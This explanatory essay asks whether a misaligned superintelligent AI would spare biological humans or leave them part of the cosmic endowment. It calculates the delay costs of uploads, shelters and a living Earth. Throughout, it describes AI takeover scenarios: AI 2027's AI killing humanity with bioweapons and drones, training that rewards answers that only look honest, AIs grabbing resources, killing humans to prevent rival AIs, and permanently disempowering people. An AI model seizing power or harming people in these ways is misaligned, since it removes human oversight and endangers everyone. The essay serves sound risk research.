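# Would a space-faring AI civilisation leave resources for biological humans?

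## What must be settled before the question can be answered

Researchers who study advanced AI often suppose that AI systems will one day outperform people at nearly everything and build a civilisation that spreads from Earth to other planets, stars and eventually galaxies. Biological humans, meaning people who live in human bodies, would then have far more powerful neighbours. They might end up with nothing, keep a protected Earth, or hold a substantial share of the territory that the machines can reach.

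That territory, usually called the cosmic endowment, is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. It is enormous but finite, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, points out that matter keeps crossing a horizon beyond which no ship could get to it, until each cluster of galaxies is isolated. A civilisation that sets out later therefore has less available to it, though billions of galaxies are still within reach.

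The answer depends on what the AIs want, how they came to power, and what "leaving something" means. People who appear to disagree about the fate of humanity are often talking about different outcomes.

### Capable minds with other goals

A superintelligence is an AI, or a society of AIs, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, defines it slightly more strictly, as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. AI 2027 gives a plausible account of how this could happen without anyone wanting it. A company trains a system, Agent-4, mostly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable statements, the training process can't distinguish honest answers from those that merely look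 honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 ends up valuing finished tasks, knowledge and influence, and cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of ability can go with almost any aim. If so, a much cleverer being would not necessarily be a kinder one. As a small illustration, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn without anything resembling human passion. But the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which goals a given kind of training will produce, and an AI that learned from human writing might well pick up some human concerns.

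Resources usually help an AI achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. This is called instrumental convergence. An AI that cares only about proving theorems, for example, could prove more of them with more computers. Computers need energy and metal, and the next planet, star or galaxy holds more of both. Training may produce a jumble of wants instead of a single one. Yudkowsky expects this to make little difference, because an AI with a hundred wants would still have a reason to take more energy if just one of them could always be satisfied slightly better with one more unit.

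An AI with only easily satisfied goals might stop expanding early. This may not change much on a large scale, because those that stay at home leave the remaining resources to any that expand. Olson expects the civilisations that choose to expand, however few, to end up controlling essentially everything. He builds this into his model as an assumption, so the model isn't independent evidence for it, but the logic is simple. He lists an accident with a self-improving AI as one way such an expansion might begin, if the AI has a crude goal and no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system.

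### What humans could receive

AIs with a use for every resource could still leave some for biological humans. The possible provisions differ enormously in size, and the table lists them in order of generosity.

| Provision | What humans would have |
|---|---|
| Stored brain scans | A record from which an AI could revive people later; nobody is awake |
| Uploads | Life as software, on hardware that the AIs control |
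| Humans in shelters | Bodies, food and air inside an enclosed habitat, while the oceans and wildlife outside disappear |
| A living Earth with sunlight | The biosphere and roughly today's living space, and nothing beyond it |
| The Solar System | The Sun's whole output, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| A star or a galaxy | Room to found new societies, up to a fixed border |
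| A fixed percentage of everything | Territory that grows as the AI civilisation grows |

AI 2027 has an ending that matches the first row: the AI kills everyone, first with biological weapons and then with drones that hunt down the few survivors, and its robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans for study or revival. An upload goes further because the scanned brain is actually run. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt ranks three of the middle provisions by how much the AI would have to give up. Uploads require the least, followed by physical humans and then a preserved Earth. An AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive might therefore do so without preserving Earth. Greenblatt mentions that it might boil the oceans and keep the humans in a shelter.

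Whether the lowest rows count as survival depends partly on definition. Greenblatt counts forcibly uploading someone, or rewiring them into a very different person, as a death unless they would accept it on reflection. He defines extinction as every human dying, in this sense, within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that an AI might care slightly about something that resembles humans and build an improved imitation, which he would not count as sparing anyone. AI 2027 describes such creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves and sit in offices approving of everything the AI does.

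Two terms describe the most important parts of the table. Minimal provision is just enough to keep existing humans alive and well. A good shelter could provide this, and a living Earth would provide more than enough. A meaningful share is a fraction of the cosmic endowment large enough for humans to grow and settle space themselves. A single star is hard to classify. It would give humans vastly more energy than the sunlight Earth now receives, but it is less than a billionth of a billionth of the endowment, and a society confined to it would eventually reach a limit to its growth.

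### Alive, and with nothing more

A reader's comment under Greenblatt's notes describes a hypothetical AI that would keep humans alive but give them no share of the stars. The AI loses 1 point for every living human it kills, gains 10 points for each star that humans use as they please, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, as many as it could gain by using eight million stars. To avoid that loss, it would slow its industrial expansion, the rapid build-up of machines, power and mining that begins on Earth and moves into space. But it would still take each star for itself, because it gains 1,000 points from using a star and only 10 from letting humans use it, so humans would receive only their upkeep.

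The numbers are invented, and the commenter thought such values unlikely, but they are coherent. The AI is penalised for killing people who are alive now, which gives it no reason to want more people or to let them spread. The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction, since an AI might kill most of humanity while seizing power and later grant the survivors' descendants a galaxy.

The commenter's example describes permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps comfortably, but never regain control over their own future or anything outside their allotment. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats existential risk as a broad category that includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The two are easy to confuse in argument, but someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still think permanent disempowerment is very likely.

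Solving alignment would not by itself give most humans a share of space resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even with well-aligned AI, a few people who control it could take over, and somebody would still have to decide who owns newly valuable resources in space. It therefore rejects the common view that either alignment fails and humanity loses power for good, or it succeeds and AI solves everything else. Failed alignment could also leave humans in very different conditions, since "permanent disempowerment" covers both a crowded shelter and a thriving Solar System.

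### How the AIs came to hold power

The plainest starting point is a takeover, which usually means that AIs gain effectively all power without human consent. Greenblatt's definition is stricter in some respects, requiring that the AIs be misaligned and outside the control of any human group. It excludes cases where the AIs acquired their power through deals with humans that they largely honour, and futures in which uploads or other digital descendants of humanity hold an appreciable part of the power.

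Humans might instead hand power over, or lose it so gradually that there is no clear moment of loss. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In his scenario, people build a collective system much more powerful than they are, and eventually they cannot undo the changes because nearly all the actors in the world are AIs that do not want them undone. His interviewer asked whether humans would then be stuck on Earth while AI systems got the rest of the universe. Consent is hard to judge in such a case, because people may have agreed to every step without ever agreeing to the result.

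Humans can hand power to an AI gradually and willingly and still be killed by it later. In AI 2027, officials widen the AI's authority bit by bit because its advice is good, and citizens live on a lavish basic income. The scenario dates the last plausible chance of human control to December 2027, two and a half years before the AI starts killing people.

The remaining possibility is that humans keep legal title to everything while AIs do the work. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this arrangement in *The Age of Robots* (1993). Robots replace almost all human labour, and robot companies run industry under laws that their makers build into them. Humans keep the vote, which Moravec saw no reason to extend to machines. They use it to tax the companies and pay themselves a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

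Which arguments apply depends on which of these histories one assumes. An AI that seized power has already shown that it will override people, whereas we would know much less about one that received power gradually. A violent seizure could also kill billions of people before any expansion into space. If humans still own the companies, they need enforceable claims to resources beyond Earth rather than a gift, and those claims must hold even against the agents acting for them, which would be far cleverer than they are.

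### From Moravec's forecast to the present dispute

In Moravec's forecast, biological humans keep Earth as a comfortable, living planet, and the rest goes to machines and to people who have stopped being human. Heavy taxes on large facilities on Earth and the need for big, risky research push the robot companies out to the asteroids. Anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human limits must give up their vote, their subsidised income, police protection and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

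Moravec did not regard even Earth as permanently safe. In his forecast, when a parent company fails, its space division is no longer subject to taxes or voters' control, and its built-in laws weaken as it redesigns itself. In a version of the forecast collected by Elon University, these divisions become superintelligent "wildlife" and a serious problem for the humans living in pampered retirement on Earth. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, reports that Moravec expected the machines' civilisation to absorb Earth eventually and thought this desirable.

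In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", and again in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the term "cosmic endowment" familiar, Bostrom estimated how many lives the reachable universe could support. His estimates are so large that, by this measure, humanity seems to lose nearly everything it could have gained if it keeps only Earth.

The current dispute over whether AIs would spare humans dates from June 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky took orthogonality and instrumental convergence as given and argued that, with existing techniques, even building an AI that does not take everyone apart is lethally hard. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, granting at the outset that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

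The two camps addressed this question more directly a year later, in the comments on Soares's post. Soares had argued that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone. Christiano answered that the key question was whether an AI would care a tiny amount, since keeping humans alive would take so little of its resources. Soares then conceded that he was not confident humanity would miss out on a small future, such as one on an asteroid turned into a computer or in an alien zoo, but he thought this mattered little compared with the endowment. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

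They hardly disagreed about whether AIs that had seized power would give humans a large part of the universe. Neither Christiano in that exchange nor Greenblatt in his notes argues that they would, and their relative optimism is about whether humans would survive.

### The size of space

An AI civilisation with all of space available might still take Earth's resources. The most common first mistake is to assume that AIs would leave Earth alone because space is huge. Yudkowsky argued against this in a 2024 essay, using the French billionaire Bernard Arnault as his example. Arnault's $170 billion is no reason to expect him to send a stranger $77, although $77 is about as small a share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Similarly, an AI civilisation might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light. It would lose a little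 energy by leaving a gap for Earth, and an AI with no interest in Earth has no reason to give up even a little.

Yudkowsky himself insists that the analogy is narrow. It shows that having to give up very little is not in itself a reason to give it up. If an AI has some reason to spare humans, however, the small amount required matters a great deal. Yudkowsky accepts this too, agreeing in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that an AI would need to care about humans only by a very tiny fraction to spare them. Because space is so vast, even a faint preference can therefore be enough to leave Earth habitable. But a meaningful share of the universe's resources, such as one per cent, is the same fraction however large the universe is, so AIs that can use all of them would need a much stronger reason to give up that much.

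## Calculating what it would cost to spare humans

An AI civilisation that spares humans gives up the matter and energy they use. It may also have to build more slowly at first, while its factories share a planet with people. Any such delay would be a far greater loss than the matter and energy. Following an expansion from its first solar panels to its most distant galaxies shows why.

### From the first solar panels to the galaxies

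The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, based on the yearly total in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), so the Sun's output is nearly 20 trillion times human use. An AI civilisation would need a Dyson swarm around the whole star to capture it all.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. It uses what Armstrong and Sandberg call exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone plans to build it. Construction begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and launch it into orbit, where other machines turn it into thin mirrors. The mirrors concentrate sunlight, and the swarm beams power back to Mercury to dig up more rock.

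The swarm grows very quickly because the mirrors are light and the sunlight near Mercury is strong, at about 9,000 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of that, 300 watts, goes into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so 300 watts can lift roughly a tonne a year. If half of that tonne goes into collectors weighing just under four kilograms per square metre, each square metre supplies material for about 130 more every year. Processing the material and putting it in place takes five years in their model, so the swarm can grow several hundredfold in each five-year cycle. About six cycles are enough to go from one square kilometre to a complete shell. Their own calculation gives 31 years, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four.

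The finished swarm could then launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from whatever it lands on. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still produce an oak. A probe with fusion rockets would weigh 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for braking, and travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours. Probes at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99 per cent could reach 4.1 billion.

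The 30-gram replicator is a bold assumption. With a 500-tonne replicator, the paper's upper limit, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. But an AI must build its swarm and power its launch whether or not it spares humans, so only the extra time needed to spare them counts towards the cost.

### What a month of delay costs

The resources lost to a late start depend on how quickly cosmic expansion puts galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower because they count only bright galaxies and assume probes slower than light.

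The radius of Ord's sphere shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

A year's delay loses one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion, or about three galaxies. A month's delay loses a twelfth as much, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or a quarter of a galaxy.

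Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets nearly the same radius, 16.7 billion light years, and the yearly loss follows from his formula. The furthest a probe can travel is the integral of v ÷ a(t) from the launch date to the infinite future, where v is the probe's speed and a(t) is the scale of the universe compared with today. Launching a year later removes the first year from the integral, when a(t) is 1, so a probe at the speed of light loses one light year of range. At half that speed, the loss and the total range are both halved, so the fraction lost is the same. Ord finds that this holds well for speeds from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light.

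By Ord's calculation, an AI would lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies by waiting about 50 million years, and 20 per cent by waiting a billion years. He assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration faded instead, galaxies might never slip out of reach, and the AI would lose even less by waiting.

A delay on Earth might not delay the launch at all. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft by as little as one part in 5 billion, so an AI might spend years perfecting its probes. If protecting humans set its factories back a month during that time, they might still be ready when the probes were. But perfecting the probes would take a lot of computing, and slower factories mean fewer computers. It is safest to count every month of industrial delay as a month's delay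 to the launch, which if anything overstates the delay.

### Sunlight, bodies and food

A swarm also loses energy if it lets sunlight through to Earth. Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, a figure he got from an AI model and then checked roughly himself. Earth blocks sunlight like a disc with a radius of 6,370 kilometres, and by the time the light reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, the value that Nachtrieb and Smith also obtain. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

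Yudkowsky allows 100 watts for each human body, about 2,000 kilocalories a day, and calculates that all of humanity would need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

Yudkowsky's figure covers the energy in people's food but not the light needed to grow it. Crops store roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, and people can eat perhaps half of what grows. Feeding eight billion people would then take 160 trillion watts of light, 200 times his figure. Adding all the energy that people use today brings the total to 180 trillion watts. This is a thousandth of Earth's sunlight and about half a trillionth of the Sun's output, so sheltered humans could eat and live as well as they do now on much less energy than it would take to light the whole planet.

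To keep the whole planet lit, the swarm would need a gap that follows Earth around the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, to leave the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth. A gap covering only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm, the same as Earth's share of the light, would be about 5,000 kilometres across. It would expose so little of the disc that Earth would receive roughly a thirty-thousandth of normal sunlight. Most of the light passing through the larger gap would miss Earth, and collectors further out could catch it. With those collectors, the energy lost could still come close to Yudkowsky's figure.

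A permanently open ring along Earth's orbit would avoid the need to track the planet. If the Sun were a point of light, the ring would need to be only as wide as Earth's shadow path. It would then take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times Earth's share of the light. A ring wide enough to show the Sun's whole disc would take up about 0.7 per cent. Keeping the ring clear would also be complicated, because anything orbiting the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each circuit, and the collectors would have to turn edge-on as they crossed.

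The difference between these designs hardly matters for an AI with galaxies to settle. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch by about 10 millionths of a second, and the wide ring would lengthen it by about two and a half minutes. In their 11,400-year version, leaving Earth its sunlight would add less than three minutes.

A swarm with no gap would not necessarily freeze Earth. The energy it used would eventually leave as heat, so much of the blocked sunlight's energy could still reach Earth as infrared. But crops can't grow on infrared, so humans would depend on artificial light to grow food.

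All of these calculations assume that the AI leaves the Sun burning. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would want the Sun's material and would turn at least half of its mass-energy into computers, fuel and other machinery within 10,000 years. This argument has a physical basis, since according to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. For such an AI, preserving the Sun would mean giving up most of the Sun's material, not just a small fraction of its light.

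One star is still at most 10⁻²¹ of the endowment, which is less than the AI would lose by setting out a thousandth of a second late. The AI could also take the Sun apart and light Earth by other means. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would require about two kilograms of mass-energy per second, or 34 kilograms of matter per second at the black hole's efficiency. Earth would need new sources of both gravity and light, so this would be a huge engineering project, but it would use a trivial amount of fuel.

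### Heat and the first factories

The months an AI might lose at the beginning are a much more serious loss, and heat is the main reason. Every machine eventually turns the energy it uses into heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith use the standard law that a body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If fusion reactors on Earth release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat away too.

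Applying this law to today's average surface temperature of about 15°C gives rough limits. Industry could use about 80 times as much power as people use now before it warmed the planet by one degree. At about 11,000 times present use, the oceans would boil. These figures ignore changes in clouds and water vapour, which could lower the limits. An industry that doubled in size every year would go from today's energy use to boiling the oceans in less than 14 years, and would still be using less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

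Earth can therefore house only the early part of the expansion, but it is most useful then because the mines, power stations and factories are already here. An AI in a hurry would have reason to keep building on Earth until the heat began to damage its machines, which can tolerate far more heat than people can. An AI that wanted to preserve the oceans and wildlife would have to stop much earlier and build more in space.

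Armstrong and Sandberg's figures give a rough idea of how long that might take. Going from 80 times present energy use to 11,000 times takes about seven doublings. Their swarm doubles about 55 times in 31 years, or once every seven months on average. If the AI had to do all seven doublings in space, they would take about four years, and that delay would reduce the endowment by a fraction of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true delay could be shorter, since growth on Earth would also have taken some time, or longer if people needed protection from more than heat, such as from mining and pollution.

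A temporary slowdown of this kind matters so much because growth is exponential. If a young industry falls four years behind and then grows at its usual rate, it stays four years behind until the swarm is complete, and every probe leaves four years late. By contrast, a gap in the finished swarm only makes the last step very slightly slower.

Sheltering people would delay the AI less than preserving Earth would. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make the shelters, pause while it moved people inside, and then finish heating the planet. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping physical humans alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

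Uploading everyone would require almost no material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would take up 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond could hold about as many brains as there are people in Britain. At that density, all eight billion people would fit in about 130 grams. The AI would still have to find and scan them all before its industry killed them, so it would again mainly lose time.

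### The price of each provision

Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Christiano's range for sparing humans is from a billionth to a trillionth. At Ord's rate of loss, five and a half years of delay would lose a billionth, and about two days would lose a trillionth.

These estimates are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. The astronomy behind the estimates is fairly solid, but nobody knows how fast an AI could build factories or how much humans would get in its way. Two days is very little time to find and scan eight billion people, so a trillionth seems too low unless the AI could do most of this work while building other things.

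The table applies Ord's rate to the provisions, assuming that the AI values all reachable resources equally whenever it gets them.

| Provision | What the AI gives up | Share of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Two days, on Greenblatt's guess | 10⁻¹² |
| Humans in shelters | A month to a year | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A living Earth with sunlight | One to four years | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
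| The Solar System, once the probes have left | One star, plus the cost of keeping humans alive until then | 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²¹, plus one of the rows above |
| The Solar System from the start | About 40 years, to build the first swarm elsewhere | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| An average galaxy | One of 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One per cent of everything | As much as 50 million years of delay | 10⁻² |

The two rows for the Solar System differ so much because the AI needs the Sun most at the beginning. If humans kept all of it from the start, the AI would have to travel to another star before it could build a swarm. The nearest is 4.25 light years away, a trip of more than eight years at half the speed of light, and building the swarm would take another 31 years. Once the probes had left, the AI would lose almost nothing by handing over the Sun.

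An AI would lose about as much by giving up an average galaxy as by delaying four months. If it had already delayed a year to keep humans in shelters, giving them a galaxy too would add less than a third to its loss. Giving humans one per cent of everything would take ten million times as much as the billionth that Greenblatt treats as the upper limit for preserving Earth.

A year's delay means losing less than a billionth of the endowment, but in absolute terms that is three galaxies, each with many billions of stars.

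### What would raise the price

The low estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humans depend heavily on its patience, meaning how little it discounts resources it gets later. Suppose an AI values resources 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait. With a month's delay, it would lose about one part in 1,200 of their value, more than 50 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. If it delayed four years to preserve Earth, it would lose about 4 per cent of everything it values.

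Much less impatience would still matter. Greenblatt warns that a very small motivation to spare humans may not be enough if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million of the value at stake. An AI would lose one part in a million each month if it discounted the future by only 0.0012 per cent a year, far less than human investors usually do.

But an AI with even this slight impatience would care little about distant galaxies. The value it placed on a future resource would halve with about every 58,000 years of delay, whereas Ord calculates that reaching half of the reachable galaxies takes 30 billion years at the speed of light. So anyone who argues that an AI would kill humans to reach distant galaxies sooner is assuming an extremely patient AI, which would lose little by waiting a few years. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be more likely to accept a deal with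 humans and less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what they wanted might lose its value before they had finished. An AI racing against rivals could also behave impatiently, whatever its values.

An impatient AI would lose more from delay, but it would still give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. An AI that discounted the future at 1 per cent a year would care mostly about stars within a few hundred light years. If it spread at nearly the speed of light, those stars would together still be worth about 100,000 times as much to it as the Sun. Earth's sunlight would be a few parts in 10¹⁵ of everything it valued.

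Resources near Earth can at first be worth far more than their size suggests, even to a patient AI. If using Earth's crust and oceans freely would bring the launch forward by a month, they are worth a quarter of a galaxy to it, although Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. They lose nearly all of that value once the AI has plenty of industry elsewhere. Sparing humans would therefore set the AI back most in the first few years or decades. After that, it would gain almost nothing by destroying Earth, and restoring a damaged Earth or giving its survivors more room would take very little of its resources.

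Sparing humans would take more energy later if their population grew. The 180 trillion watts covers food and present energy use for eight billion people. If their number grew by 1 per cent a year and energy use per person stayed the same, they would need all of Earth's sunlight in about 700 years and the Sun's whole output in about 2,900. Nachtrieb and Smith report that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev made a similar calculation in 1964, finding that energy demand growing at 1 per cent a year would reach the Sun's full output in 3,200 years.

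Settling other stars would extend this growth only for a while. Nachtrieb and Smith note that a civilisation spreading through space as a sphere can't expand faster than light. At 1 per cent growth a year, its boundary would have to move at that speed once it was 300 light years from the Sun, and growth would then slow. A billionth of the endowment might be enough to keep the people alive at the takeover safe, along with their descendants if the population stayed about the same size. If the population kept growing, humans would eventually need growing territory too, and the share of the endowment required would move towards the last row of the table.

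## Judging whether an AI in power would care about humans

Keeping humans alive would take about a billionth of a patient AI's resources, or less. Suppose a misaligned AI already holds all power, so nobody can force it to set those resources aside, and nobody offers it anything in return for doing so. Humans then survive only if the AI has some wish of its own to keep them alive.

### What follows from indifference

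*But why would the AI kill us?* by Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans wouldn't have to choose between Earth's resources and those in space. It could mine the asteroids, take the Sun's light and also burn Earth's plants and animals, provided that burning them released more energy than it took to collect them. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's work and let it acquire a few more galaxies.

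Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might become its rival. He expects the AI to find it easier to kill everyone than to watch everyone forever. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take little energy compared with what human bodies use. If that is right, an AI with any wish to keep people alive could guard against a rival without killing them, and only an indifferent AI would kill them for this reason.

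Farm animals show what happens to animals that people find useful but don't care about. The number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and Soares thinks horses remain because some people like them. Cows are still numerous partly because nobody can yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful. Humans under an indifferent AI would be in the same position as cows, surviving only until the AI found a better use for their atoms.

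An AI with modest goals could still endanger humans. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to paint one car red. Even this AI could use more energy to become more certain that the car was red and to build defences against anyone who might repaint it. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and without a reason to be careful, it could make the planet uninhabitable on the way to getting what it wanted.

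Yudkowsky's comparison with the billionaire Bernard Arnault can be put in terms of two fractions of an AI's resources: the fraction it gives up by sparing humans, and the largest fraction it would be willing to give up to keep them alive. The AI spares humans if the second is greater than the first. Space is so large that the first fraction is tiny, but an AI indifferent to humans would not give up even that much. The comparison doesn't show how likely an AI is to care whether humans survive.

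In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky also argues that a mind with random wants would probably not happen to want humans. He compares this to Arnault spending his fortune on random things at $77 each. Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that he could buy. But humans are not a random item, because they would have built the AI, written much of what it learned from, and for a time been the most powerful other agents it dealt with. Christiano makes this point in his comments under Soares's post, where he says there are many plausible ways to care a little about the civilisation that created you.

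Christiano adds that an AI might dislike humans as well as like them. If *v* were negative, because the AI slightly disliked humans, it would kill them even if it gained nothing else by doing so. It might also want Earth in particular, for example as the site of a giant data centre. He thinks preferences like these are more likely to lead an AI to kill people than complete indifference is.

### Why a little kindness might be common

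Christiano set out his full case in 2023, in a long exchange with Soares. He uses "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring whether existing weak agents get what they want. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would devote to this. An AI with a kindness of one billionth wouldn't make any real sacrifice for humans, but it would make a trivial effort to let them live well.

His argument begins with people, the only highly intelligent minds available to study before AI. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year and a millionth about $100 million. He thinks people would collectively spend much more than a millionth on the preferences of whatever weaker creatures exist, and more than a trillionth on many odder causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Someone who is confident that an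 AI will spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness is therefore predicting that it will be at least a million times less kind than humans are.

Christiano then argues that a messy set of preferences gives kindness many chances to appear. To take an invented example, if an AI had 1,000 separate preferences, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance of getting at least one kind preference would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. That one preference would need little influence over the AI to receive a billionth of its resources. But the calculation assumes that the preferences are independent. If the same training process formed them all in the same way, there might effectively be only a few chances. Christiano allows for this, saying that less correlated preferences give more chances.

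The argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that a single insatiable want is enough to keep an AI expanding. Such an AI might take nearly every galaxy because of one want and leave Earth alone because of another, so humans would survive without getting a meaningful share of the resources.

The last step concerns selection, meaning any process that favours some traits over others. An agent that gave away half of what it had would lose out to less generous rivals, but one that gave away a billionth would hardly be at a disadvantage. Christiano concludes that we can't infer much from selection about whether such a small amount of kindness will exist, because it depends on accidents of how minds form. In some ways, AIs are more likely to turn out kind than humans were. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind to weaker species, whereas developers train AIs on the writing of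 kind people and reward them for treating users well. So an AI that developers fail to align might still have some kindness.

### Whether the human example carries over to AI

Yudkowsky answered that human kindness came from a particular history, little of which an AI would share. Early humans needed to trade favours and couldn't keep exact track of who owed what or who was related to whom. The people nearby were usually allies, and empathy was a convenient way to predict what they would do. Religion and a belief in objective morality also played a part.

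Christiano thought that kindness was less likely to be a fluke if it had many causes. If ten separate things made people kinder, some other kind of mind would probably have its own ten. The combined effect of many causes also varies less, in proportion to its size, than the effect of a single cause, just as the total of ten dice varies proportionally less than the roll of one. But this helps only if similar kinds of causes shape AIs, which Yudkowsky doubts.

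Humans are also a single case, and we might be focusing on kindness only because we happen to have it. It would be a mistake of this kind to predict that AIs would love ice cream because humans do. Christiano points out that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species itself was not. We would therefore be asking about kindness however humans had turned out, which makes human kindness fair evidence. One participant in the exchange became more optimistic about aliens for this reason but remained pessimistic about AIs. That seems reasonable, since humans are evolved social animals and so are stronger evidence about other evolved social animals than about AIs.

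The human example is not very reassuring. The book's supplement points out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them. Few people wish chimpanzees harm, but people want the land and wood in the forests where chimpanzees live. Other critics of Christiano add that people spend much more on meat, milk and eggs than on protecting animals. So a species can evidently devote more than a millionth of its resources to kindness and still kill weaker creatures in enormous numbers.

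Christiano answers that people kill cows because they gain something substantial from it. A farmer who leaves a forest standing may give up much of his income, while a patient AI would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth habitable. The chimpanzees' situation would be a better guide to how an impatient AI would treat humans, because such an AI would lose far more by building slowly.

Further training is a more serious difficulty, and the one Christiano found most compelling. Evolution made people kind before they were very clever, and they then became clever much faster than evolution could keep changing them. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training has more opportunity to remove habits that don't help. Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it spent long enough on tasks where kindness was a significant handicap, but he doubts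 that most training is like this. Wishing its users well doesn't make an AI worse at writing software for them, though it might handicap an AI that spent years practising ruthless competition.

An AI that starts out kind to humans could also reason its way to a different view. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, compared this with the loss of belief in gods. People once cared about spirits they believed made their crops grow. Their descendants don't feel they have betrayed the spirits, because they no longer believe in them. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "weak agent" and "preference" were confused ideas and base its kindness on something else. It might come to care equally about every mind that could exist, and replace living humans with minds it considered better.

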